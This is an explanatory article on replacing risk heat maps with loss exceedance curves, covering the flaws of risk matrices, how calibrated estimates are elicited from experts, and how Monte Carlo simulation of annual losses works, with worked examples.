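# Loss exceedance curves and Monte Carlo simulation as replacements for risk heat maps

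## What a heat map shows and what a loss curve shows instead

A risk heat map, or risk matrix, is a grid on which an organisation places risks by rough categories of likelihood and impact. Colours from green to red mark how seriously managers should take the risks in each cell. Hospitals, oil companies, defence ministries and weather services use these grids. A loss exceedance curve is a graph of the probability that total loss over a period, usually a year, will exceed each possible amount. To draw one, analysts ask experts for probabilities and ranges of loss, then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which makes thousands of random draws from those estimates to simulate possible years. They compare the result with a risk tolerance curve, which shows, for each amount, the highest probability of a greater loss that the organisation says it will accept. Since the late 2000s, critics, many of them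 in decision analysis and cyber security, have urged organisations to replace the grid with the curve.

### How a five-by-five grid works

The most common size for a risk heat map is five rows by five columns, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a digest of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel on the oil and gas industry. The Business Services Organisation's *Model matrix* (2026), from Northern Ireland's health service, is a typical example. The user describes the risk by the harm it might cause, uses a table of descriptions to pick a consequence score from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and picks a likelihood score from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). Multiplying the two gives the risk score. Scores of 1 to 3 count as low, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. The grade helps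 determine who manages the risk, which risks get attention first and whether managers may accept a risk as it is.

East London NHS Foundation Trust, or ELFT, uses the same scores but attaches a frequency to each likelihood word. For legal claims against the trust, the grid in ELFT's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022) comes out like this:

| Consequence (size of claim) | 1 Rare (once in 100 years) | 2 Unlikely (once in 10 years) | 3 Possible (once a year) | 4 Likely (once a month) | 5 Almost certain (every 4 days) |
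|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Catastrophic (over £1 million) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 Major (£100,000 to £1 million) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3 Moderate (£10,000 to £100,000) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 Minor (under £10,000) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 Negligible (remote chance of a claim) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Many grids are vaguer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows bands to be defined by words alone, such as "remote" and "severe", or by numerical limits. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices while listing their faults, values them for getting timely results from a workshop and for presenting data.

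### Where the scores go wrong

ELFT's bands have real units, so anyone can check the scores against what they stand in for, average loss per year (frequency times size).

Multiplying the scores is the first problem, because they are ordinal. They put the bands in order, but the gap between 1 and 2 has no fixed relation to the gap between 4 and 5. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", yet the same operation seems legitimate once digits replace the words. On a 1 to 5 scale, a catastrophic, rare claim scores 5 (5 × 1) and a moderate, unlikely one scores 6 (3 × 2). If both scales are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, another scheme Krisper lists, the bands stay in the same order, but the first claim scores 16 and the second 8. In ELFT's units the second numbering happens to rank the claims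 correctly, since more than £1 million once a century averages over £10,000 a year, and at most £100,000 once a decade averages no more than that. Adding the original scores would also have worked here, because each step on either scale is roughly tenfold. The scores therefore behave like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them.

One cell can also hold risks of very different sizes, a fault critics call range compression. A £2 million claim once a century averages £20,000 a year and a £200 million claim at the same frequency averages £2 million a year, yet both score 5. JPT describes an oil-industry grid whose top band starts at $20 million, so it would rate a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss as equally severe. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), which set off much of the later criticism, reports that typical matrices can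 correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

Worse, the grid can put a smaller risk above a larger one. On ELFT's scales, a £50 million claim once a century scores 5, which would be moderate in the Business Services Organisation's bands. A £50,000 claim every year scores 9, or high, although the first risk averages £500,000 a year, ten times as much. Krisper repeats an example in which Cox applies an American military standard to fuel leaks. A one-ounce leak five times an hour rates medium because each spill is negligible, while a ten-pound leak once a week rates high, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

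Cox showed that such errors can outnumber correct rankings when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, though its frequency times its severity is only 0.065. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is rated low, but its product is about 0.14. Every medium hazard on that line has a smaller product than every low one, so ordering such pairs at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

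How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used Canadian data to test a matrix on twelve infections that donated blood can carry. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), the condition Cox warned about, but the matrix put none of the twelve in a higher grade than a larger risk. An inversion appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the real infections were in the lowest grade, where the matrix had little chance to misplace them. Even within that grade, the calculated risks differed a thousandfold. Vatanpour and colleagues would use matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them, Cox asked for caution and careful explanation, and Krisper would drop them.

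### What the curve plots

Each mark on a conventional heat map stands for one outcome at one likelihood, but few risks have only one possible outcome. Tony Martin-Vegue, writing for ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, gives the example of ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. His illustrative losses run from $1,000 to $100 million, and no single cell can represent that range.

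A loss exceedance curve keeps it. Write L for the total loss in a year and x for any amount on the horizontal axis. The height of the curve at x is

P(L > x),

the probability that the year's loss is greater than x. Statisticians call this the complementary cumulative distribution function: one minus the probability that the loss is x or less. The curve can never rise from left to right, since any year that costs more than £10 million also costs more than £5 million.

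TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, builds a risk curve from two accidents that cannot both happen in the same year. One kills 10 people and has a 1% probability per year; the other kills 100 and has a 0.1% probability. With millions of pounds in place of deaths, the year's loss is zero with probability 98.9%, £10 million with probability 1% and £100 million with probability 0.1%. The curve therefore starts at 1.1%, the probability of any loss, then drops to 0.1% at £10 million and to zero at £100 million.

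At £50 million on the horizontal axis, the curve's height shows a 0.1% (one in 1,000) chance of losing more than that amount in a year. A line drawn across from 1% on the vertical axis reaches the curve at £10 million, the smallest amount that the year's loss has no more than a 1% chance of exceeding. With more risks, and a range of possible loss sizes for each, the staircase smooths into a curve.

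A reader needs to know whether a curve's probabilities are per event or per year. Martin-Vegue's ransomware curve shows a 60% chance of losing more than $20 million and a 20% chance of losing more than $60 million, but only if an attack occurs. If there were a 10% chance of one attack in a year and no chance of a second, the annual probabilities would be 6% and 2%. Comparing the 60% with an annual risk tolerance would then overstate the probability tenfold.

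The expected annual loss is the average over all simulated years. In the two-accident case it is 1% of £10 million plus 0.1% of £100 million, or £200,000. It also equals the area under the curve:

E[L] = ∫₀^∞ P(L > x) dx.

Here that area is 1.1% of the first £10 million plus 0.1% of the next £90 million, or £200,000. This figure is useful for setting budgets but describes the risk poorly, because a firm that loses exactly £200,000 every year has the same expected annual loss as one that loses nothing in 989 years out of 1,000 and might not survive the other 11. *Risk Analysis Results*, a US Army Corps of Engineers guide to its software for dam and levee safety, gives the example of a structure with a failure probability of 8.8 in a million per year, where failure would cause 131.5 extra deaths on average. The product is about 0.0012 deaths a year, which does not show that the deaths would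 come from a single rare accident.

Heat maps and exceedance curves are more closely related than the dispute between their supporters suggests. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025), from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, shows how a matrix for storm warnings can misfire and how an exceedance curve can fix it. In one example, a warning requires at least a 10% chance in at least one column. A forecast of 9% moderate, 9% severe and 9% extreme weather triggers nothing, while 11% moderate with no chance of anything worse triggers a yellow warning. The paper relabels the columns "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", and fills each one from an exceedance curve. The first forecast then correctly shows 27% in the "moderate or worse" column. The repaired matrix is a coarse copy of the curve, and filling it in requires several points on the curve.

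### From reactor siting to cyber security

The exceedance plot has its roots in nuclear engineering. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British reactor safety specialist, proposed a limit line giving the acceptable frequency of accidental radioactive iodine releases of each size. Beattie (1975) used the line in a reactor siting study to calculate the highest risk to any one member of the public from a reactor that conformed to it. Farmer's line described what society should accept, so it was closer to a tolerance curve than to an estimate of what a given reactor would do. Engineers later plotted estimated risks on similar axes, and the US Army Corps of Engineers notes that the exceedance plot is now called Farmer's diagram or an F–N curve. The second name is usual when the horizontal axis shows the number of deaths.

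The theory behind the exceedance curve comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which defines risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The National Academies' *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996), a report on a US nuclear waste repository, presents the curve as one way of adding those triplets together.

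Insurers use the same mathematics for hurricanes and earthquakes. Their catastrophe models simulate disasters striking the properties a company has insured and produce a distribution of losses. The company uses this distribution to find its average annual loss and its probable maximum loss. Those figures help determine how much reinsurance it buys and, in Europe, how much capital regulators require it to hold.

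Quantitative risk methods came later to cyber security. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) ranks Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) among the most established quantitative frameworks in the field. FAIR splits risk into how often loss events happen and how much they cost. Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, attacked scoring methods in *The Failure of Risk Management* (2009). He then wrote *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) with Richard Seiersen, a security executive, and the book presented the exceedance curve to security managers. According to the summary in *MAGIC* (Battaglioni, Rafaiani and colleagues, 2022), experts using the book's method give each threat a probability and a 90% interval for its cost, which is a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. A simulation then turns those inputs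 into the curve.

### Numbers, distributions and tolerances

Advocates of the curve tend to make three recommendations in one breath, and the arguments for them are different.

One recommendation is to replace scores with actual probabilities and amounts of money. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* asks NIST, the American standards agency, not to imply that semi-quantitative scoring is a quantitative method. The inversions that Cox and Krisper describe support only this recommendation, because in each of them the correct answer is frequency times size. An analyst with one honest estimate of each would get the ranking right without a simulation or a curve.

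There are two reasons to use distributions rather than averages alone. First, the two firms with the same £200,000 average have very different prospects. Second, analysts need to combine risks. According to an international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, users of a matrix cannot do this, because no number of low risks makes a medium one. Expected losses in money can be added, but their sum doesn't show how likely a ruinous year is. To estimate that, an analyst needs the spread of each loss and some view of whether the losses tend to occur together, which requires much more from the experts than a single best guess.

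Setting a risk tolerance is a value judgment that no calculation can make. A heat map implies a tolerance, since red conventionally means unacceptable, but not in units that anyone can compare with a balance sheet. An insurer can use a loss curve to price reinsurance without stating a tolerance. Krisper, who wants to abandon risk matrices, admits that the threshold in a quantitative method is also arbitrary; its advantage is that managers have to write it down as a probability and an amount.

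The case against heat maps does not prove that loss curves lead to better decisions. Cox found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve risk management, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that they do. But Krisper concedes that quantitative methods are hard to check too, because years can pass between an assessment and the event it concerns, and the people who made the estimate have often left by then.

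## Getting calibrated probabilities and loss ranges from experts

Few organisations have suffered enough serious losses to estimate probabilities and loss sizes from their own records, so most of the inputs to a loss curve come from experts. For each risk, an expert gives a yearly probability, or a rate if the event could happen several times a year, and a 90% interval for the loss. For payment fraud, the answers might be 15% a year and £50,000 to £2 million. This means the expert believes that, if a fraud happens, there is a 5% chance the loss will be below £50,000 and a 5% chance it will be above £2 million. An analyst then fits a probability distribution to the two ends of the interval.

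The wording of the loss question determines which range an expert gives. "What would one fraud cost?" elicits outcome variability, the spread from one event to the next, while "What do frauds cost on average?" elicits only the expert's uncertainty about a single parameter. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, asks for intervals around the average and acknowledges that this probably understates the total risk when losses have a heavy tail. A curve meant to show the chance of a ruinous year needs the range for a single event.

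### Calibration training, step by step

Calibrated experts are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Hubbard's consultancy sells a three-to-four-hour online course meant to teach this skill. Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024) describes its contents.

Trainees start with a quiz. They mark ten statements true or false, rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%, and give 90% intervals for ten quantities, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. Then they count how many intervals contain the true value.

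Suppose a trainee's ten intervals contain only five answers. A calibrated person would average nine. If each interval really had a 90% chance of success, the probability of five hits or fewer would be

P(X ≤ 5) = Σₖ₌₀⁵ C(10, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0016,

or about one in 600. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the trainee is almost certainly overconfident. Ten questions are too few to show by how much, since five hits are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). A score of seven would be harder to interpret, because a calibrated person gets seven or fewer about 7% of the time.

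If the trainee's true hit rate is 50% and the misses fall equally on both sides, a quarter of the answers lie above the upper bound, instead of the 5% the trainee allowed for. In a risk model, losses would exceed the upper bound five times as often as modeled. With normally distributed errors, the intervals would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain 90% of the answers.

The course's main tool for correcting this is the equivalent-bet test. Trainees imagine two games with a $1,000 prize. In one, they win if their answer is correct. In the other, they spin a wheel whose chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Trainees who prefer the wheel are less sure than they claimed and should lower their confidence, while those who prefer to bet on their answer should raise it. They adjust until they have no preference. For an interval, they test each end separately against a wheel that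 wins 95% of the time. If a trainee would rather spin the wheel than bet that the true value is below the upper bound, that bound is too low.

The course also tells trainees to begin with extremely wide intervals and narrow them, because people who start with narrow ones seldom widen them enough. Trainees then do a premortem, in which they assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and revise it. After each test, they see the correct answers and compare their hit rate with the target. The six tests contain 100 questions of each type in total. If trainees score below 14 out of 20 on intervals, the course warns them that they are probably overconfident. This threshold is lenient, since someone whose 90% intervals contain the answer only 75% of the time would score at least 14 nearly four times in five.

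### Scoring probabilities

Yes-or-no forecasts need a different measure, and the usual one is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

If an analyst gives four events probabilities of 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04. The Brier score is their average, 0.50 / 4 = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If half of all the events happen, that person is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score penalises this weakness, which a calibration check would miss.

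The Brier score is much less informative about rare events. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². For an event with a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 2% can expect 0.0100. The 2% forecast doubles the risk's contribution to the expected annual loss but changes the expected score by only 0.0001.

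### How overconfident experts are, and how much training helps

Knowing a subject improves calibration only slightly. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on 40 questions. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts' intervals contained the correct answer 44% of the time on questions about percentages and 43% on questions about quantities, compared with 41% and 36% for novices. Earlier studies had typically found hit rates between 30% and 60%.

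The experts knew more, so their intervals were centred closer to the truth. But on the percentage questions their intervals were also narrower, so they contained the truth no more often. When McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for these questions, the students overestimated the experts, expecting their intervals to contain the right answer about 75% of the time. A risk manager who relies on a security chief's unaided range is likely to make the same mistake.

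Training helps with intervals. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on city populations before and after Hubbard's course. Their published averages imply that the share of 90% intervals containing the true population rose from roughly 40% to roughly 70%. This was a large gain, but the analysts were still overconfident. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from taking a similar test twice.

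The same analysts were already underconfident on true-or-false questions before the course, and it made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general and did not teach people to judge how much they knew. Models that produce loss curves require both kinds of answer. Lower confidence helped on the interval task, which resembles estimating a loss range, but hurt on the true-or-false task, which is closer to estimating a yearly probability.

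Calibration skill learned on quiz questions carries over only partly to other subjects. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people detailed feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements. Nearly all the improvement came right after the first round of feedback, which supports keeping courses short. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

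Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested something closer to a company's situation in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*. They asked 54 current and recent petroleum students for 80% intervals and sent 25 of them a document that explained their overconfidence and how to reduce it. The trained group's hit rate on general knowledge rose from 42% to 59%. On petroleum engineering, their own field, it was 50%, almost the same as the untrained group's. The trained group had started slightly behind, so about half of the improvement may have carried over, but Babadimas and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. Sending a document is also much weaker training than a course with repeated tests.

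None of these experiments involved rare losses. The researchers could reveal the answers to the test questions immediately, whereas someone who estimates the probability of a once-in-50-years fraud may never learn how accurate the estimate was. A few hours of training are still worthwhile, because people without training give intervals that are far too narrow, and training widens them. But a good quiz score is weak evidence that an expert's estimate of 1% a year is within a factor of two, or even five, of the true probability.

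### Drawing the whole distribution

Changing how we ask for estimates may help as much as training the experts. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) showed 619 people 100 numbers between 1 and 10, each for 0.6 seconds, and asked what another 100 draws from the same source would look like. Some participants drew the whole distribution by placing 100 virtual balls into ten columns. Others answered direct questions about it, such as what the 90th of the 100 values would be in order from smallest to largest.

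When the researchers read the same statistics off the drawings, the average error was 0.94 units, compared with 2.09 for direct answers. The 80% ranges taken from the drawings covered 82% of the true distribution on average, while directly stated ranges covered 48% to 65%, depending on the wording and on whether the researchers discarded inconsistent replies. About 60% of the people asked for seven points in ascending order gave inconsistent replies, with at least one point out of order.

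These people were recalling numbers they had just seen, which is easier than forecasting a loss. Haran, in a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, found a similar advantage when people estimated unknown values. Participants who assigned probabilities to bands covering the whole range were better calibrated than those who gave an interval, and their later intervals improved too, even on unrelated questions. An analyst could do the same by asking an expert to spread 100 counters over bands of loss. The expert would then have to consider the top band, which they can ignore when giving an interval. Each counter represents 1%, so rarer losses need a finer scale.

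### Splitting a risk into factors

An expert who cannot say how often a breach will happen may still know how often attackers probe the network and how often they get through. FAIR divides the question along these lines, and the expert gives a range for each input.

| FAIR factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker reaches the asset | 50 a year |
| Probability of action | Chance that the attacker then tries something | 10% |
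| Threat event frequency | Contact frequency × probability of action | 5 a year |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds, given the attacker's capability and the strength of the defences | 4% |
| Loss event frequency | Threat event frequency × vulnerability | 0.2 a year |
| Primary loss | Direct costs, such as repairs and lost output | £400,000 per event |
| Secondary loss | Costs from the reactions of customers, regulators and others (25% chance of £2 million) | £500,000 per event on average |
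| Loss magnitude | Primary loss + secondary loss | £900,000 per event on average |

The expected annual loss is 0.2 × £900,000, or £180,000. A firm with good incident records can enter the loss event frequency directly and skip the rows for the four factors above it.

Murray and colleagues describe benefits and drawbacks of splitting a question into narrower ones. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and a detailed model shows which step a safeguard should target. But an expert who estimates whether the attackers will get in can draw on a general sense of how such attacks turn out, including by routes that nobody has listed. If the analyst asks only about named routes, the estimate omits the others. Experts may also picture different attacks when they answer the narrow questions, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not occur. Murray and colleagues therefore stop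 splitting when data exist for the overall result but not for the mechanisms behind it. They also leave out steps that an attack could succeed without, and steps whose failures an earlier step already covers.

Multiplying estimated factors adds error. Suppose an expert estimates three factors and is 90% confident that each lies between a third of the estimate and three times it. If the errors are independent and the factors follow lognormal distributions (normal on a logarithmic scale), the 90% interval for the product runs from about a seventh of the central estimate to about seven times it, because 3 raised to the power √3 is 6.7. If the expert overestimates all three factors threefold, the product is 27 times too high. Splitting an estimate into factors is worthwhile only when a direct estimate would have been less accurate than the product.

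### Combining several experts

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to average them, but the result depends heavily on what the analyst averages. Suppose one expert puts a loss between £100,000 and £200,000 and another puts it between £1 million and £1.6 million, both with 90% confidence. Averaging the bounds gives £550,000 to £900,000, but neither expert sees more than a 5% chance that the loss will fall in that range. The averaged interval also implies only a 5% chance of a loss above £900,000, although the second expert thinks such a loss at least 95% likely. Averaging the two experts' probabilities of a loss above £900,000 instead gives at least 47.5%, which preserves both their disagreement and the possibility of a large loss.

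Averaging distributions also has the better forecasting record. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data on 530 experts who had estimated 580 quantities in their own fields. Compared with a plain average of the experts' medians, averaging their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 46%. Giving more weight to experts with better records raised the improvement to 65%. An earlier draft (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) found that combining quantiles, the percentile points of each distribution, did more damage with equal weights than with performance weights.

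Plain averages of single best guesses have a further weakness. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that the errors in such guesses appear to have very heavy tails. If so, one extreme guess can dominate the average, and adding more experts may not stabilize it.

The performance weights come from Cooke's Classical Model. As *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains, experts answer calibration questions closely related to the real ones, and the researchers already know the correct answers or will learn them during the study. This avoids some of the difficulty with general-knowledge quizzes. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, which reports a World Health Organization study, gives the calculation. Each expert is scored on statistical accuracy, which measures how well their stated probabilities fit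 the known answers, and on informativeness, which rewards narrow distributions. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. Accuracy varies much more than informativeness, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving narrow ranges.

Equal weights are the practical choice for a company with five experts and no suitable calibration questions. Averaging the experts' whole distributions would still give roughly 70% of the gain, judging by Cooke's figures.

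The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is one way to run the sessions. Experts first investigate the question and answer it privately. They then see one another's answers and discuss them, to share evidence and check whether everyone has understood the question in the same way. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the coordinator combines these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

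In each round of IDEA, experts often answer a four-part question, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level seems to reduce overconfidence. A study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, found that 80% intervals produced this way contained the true value 68.1% of the time.

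*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future measurements at the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperatures and turtle strandings. The study randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and scored their estimates once the results were known. Pooled group judgements almost always scored better than individual ones, and the discussion round improved both.

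Experts may still misunderstand a question after discussing it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop that used IDEA to estimate how much AI models would help criminals write malicious software. Seven experts answered every question, and their estimates diverged widely. The researchers learned in later conversations that two experts had misread the question, and excluded their responses.

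Careful elicitation is also slow. In SaferAI's later, larger project on cyber attacks that use AI, each expert spent up to a month of part-time work on a single risk model, so the researchers also tried using language models as estimators.

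## Simulating a year of losses and reading the curve

Once experts have given, for each risk, a yearly probability and a 90% interval for its cost, an analyst has to combine these estimates into one distribution of the year's total loss. No simple formula gives that distribution, because each event may or may not happen and its cost could fall anywhere in a wide range. Monte Carlo simulation estimates the distribution by simulating many years and counting how many have large losses.

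### The algorithm

The basic version assumes that each event happens at most once a year.

1. For each risk, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below the risk's yearly probability, the event happens in this simulated year. Otherwise the loss from that risk is zero.
2. For each event that happens, draw a loss from a distribution that matches the expert's 90% interval.
3. Add the losses to get the year's total.
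4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times, for example 100,000, and keep every total.
5. Sort the totals from largest to smallest.
6. Plot each total on the horizontal axis against its rank divided by the number of simulated years.

Verisk, which builds catastrophe models for insurers, gives an example of the last two steps. In 10,000 simulated years of hurricanes, the 40th-largest total for an invented portfolio is about $154 million, so the chance of losing at least that much in a year is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. Insurers call a loss of that size the 250-year loss. The name is misleading, since the chance of at least one such year in 250 is only about 63%.

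All of this fits in a spreadsheet. For step 1, Hubbard and Seiersen, in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, use the Excel formula `=IF(rand()<P,1,0)`, where P is the yearly probability. Battaglioni and colleagues reverse the inequality in their summary of the method, which would make a 2% risk happen in 98% of years. Step 2 needs a new random number, because reusing the first one as the loss's percentile would limit a risk with a 10% probability to losses from the lowest tenth of its range.

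### From a 90% interval to a distribution

Hubbard and Seiersen's method draws losses from a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. Losses drawn this way are never negative, and the distribution has a long tail of large losses.

Suppose the expert's interval runs from a to b. In a normal distribution, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean and 5% lie more than 1.645 above it. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, then ln a = μ − 1.645σ and ln b = μ + 1.645σ. Solving for the two unknowns gives

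μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29.

To draw a loss, the computer picks a value z from a standard normal distribution and calculates e^(μ + σz). The median loss is e^μ, which equals √(ab), and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

An analyst with published loss data can use it instead of an expert's estimates. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the median and 95th percentile of losses in the firm's industry. μ is then the logarithm of the median, and σ is the difference between the logarithms of the 95th percentile and the median, divided by 1.645. According to the paper, the lognormal understates the most extreme cyber losses, and other distributions can assign them much more probability.

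### A firm with three risks

Consider a firm with three independent risks, A, B and C. B is frequent and cheap, C is rare and very expensive, and A lies between them. Losses are in millions of dollars.

| Risk | Yearly probability | 90% interval | μ | σ | Median loss | Mean loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1–100 | 2.303 | 1.400 | 10 | 26.6 | 2.66 |
| B | 30% | 0.2–5 | 0 | 0.978 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
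| C | 2% | 20–500 | 4.605 | 0.978 | 100 | 161 | 3.23 |

In one simulated year, the random numbers for the three risks might be 0.06, 0.71 and 0.44. Only the first is below its threshold, so A happens and the others do not. If the draw for A's size is z = 0.8, the year's total loss is e^(2.303 + 1.4 × 0.8), or about $31 million, all of it from A.

This firm's expected annual loss is simple enough to check by hand. It is the sum of the last column, about $6.4 million, and half of it comes from C, which causes no loss in 49 years out of 50. The calculation uses the mean of each lognormal; using the midpoint of A's interval, $50.5 million, would nearly double A's contribution. O'Reilly's *The Rapid Risk Audit*, a chapter from the second edition of Hubbard and Seiersen's book, starts with a model that gives only an average loss, then adds simulation to show the spread.

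The chance of a year with no loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.98, or 62%. The chance that at least one event alone exceeds a given amount is a good approximation for the rest of the curve. A's median loss is $10 million, so A exceeds that amount in half of the 10% of years when it happens, or 5% of all years. When C happens, it nearly always exceeds $10 million (1.98% of all years), and B hardly ever does (0.28%). The chance that none of the three exceeds it is 0.95 × 0.9972 × 0.9802, or 92.9%, which leaves a 7.1% chance that at least one does.

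| Amount ($ million) | A alone exceeds it | B alone exceeds it | C alone exceeds it | At least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 15% | 2% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.28% | 1.98% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | almost 0 | 1% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.026% | almost 0 | 0.1% | 0.13% |

The approximation misses years in which two smaller losses add up to more than the amount. Such years are rare for this firm, and a full simulation gives nearly the same curve, with chances of about 25%, 7%, 1.5% and 0.13%. B accounts for most of the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year, but almost none of the chance of losing more than $100 million or any larger amount. A safeguard against B would therefore make bad years less common but barely reduce the chance of a ruinous one.

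### Events that happen more than once

A firm can suffer several frauds in a year. To allow for this, the analyst replaces the yes-or-no draw in step 1 with a draw of the number of events, N, and then draws a separate size for each. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, sets out this version for banks. A common choice for N is the Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate λ per year:

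P(N = k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

If an expert gives a probability p of at least one event in a year, the corresponding yearly rate is λ = −ln(1 − p). For B, a 30% probability becomes a rate of 0.357. B then happens twice or more in 5% of years, and its expected annual loss rises from $0.48 million to $0.58 million, because the average annual loss is the average number of events times the average loss per event. C would happen twice in only about one year in 5,000, so the at-most-once version is good enough for it. The choice between versions matters most for frequent events, and for those an expert should give a rate anyway, since "99% likely" could mean five incidents a year or fifty.

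Because events can repeat within a year, a firm must also specify which loss the curve describes. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) explains the two versions that insurers use. The occurrence exceedance probability is the probability that the year's largest single event exceeds a given amount, and the aggregate exceedance probability is the probability that the year's total does. The second is never lower than the first. For the three-risk firm, the probabilities of exceeding $10 million are close, at 7.1% and 7.3%. For a retailer that suffers twenty thefts of $1 million every year, the probabilities of exceeding $2 million are 0% and 100%, because no single theft is that large but the total is always $20 million. A firm needs the aggregate curve to judge whether it can survive the year.

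### Why separate curves do not add up

Departments often produce their own curves, but adding the 1% loss from each (the amount that the year's loss has a 1% chance of exceeding) can give the wrong combined figure. Verisk illustrates this with ten simulated years of hurricanes and earthquakes. The second-worst hurricane year costs $888 million and the second-worst earthquake year costs $215 million, which add up to $1,103 million. Because these losses fall in different years, the second-worst year costs only $888 million when Verisk adds the losses year by year and then ranks the totals.

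For the three-risk firm, adding percentiles overstates the loss at one level and understates it at another, so the method does not always give a cautious estimate.

| Chance of exceeding the loss | A | B | C | Sum of the three | True combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10m | $2.6m | $0 | $12.6m | about $20m |
| 1% | $60m | $6m | $100m | $166m | about $145m |

At the 5% level, C contributes nothing to the sum, because it happens in only 2% of years. In the combined curve, however, C's bad years account for almost two of the five percentage points. Verisk's figures for a portfolio in two regions show the same pattern, with the combined loss slightly above the sum at 5% ($126.0 million against $124.5 million) and well below it at 1% ($902 million against $981 million).

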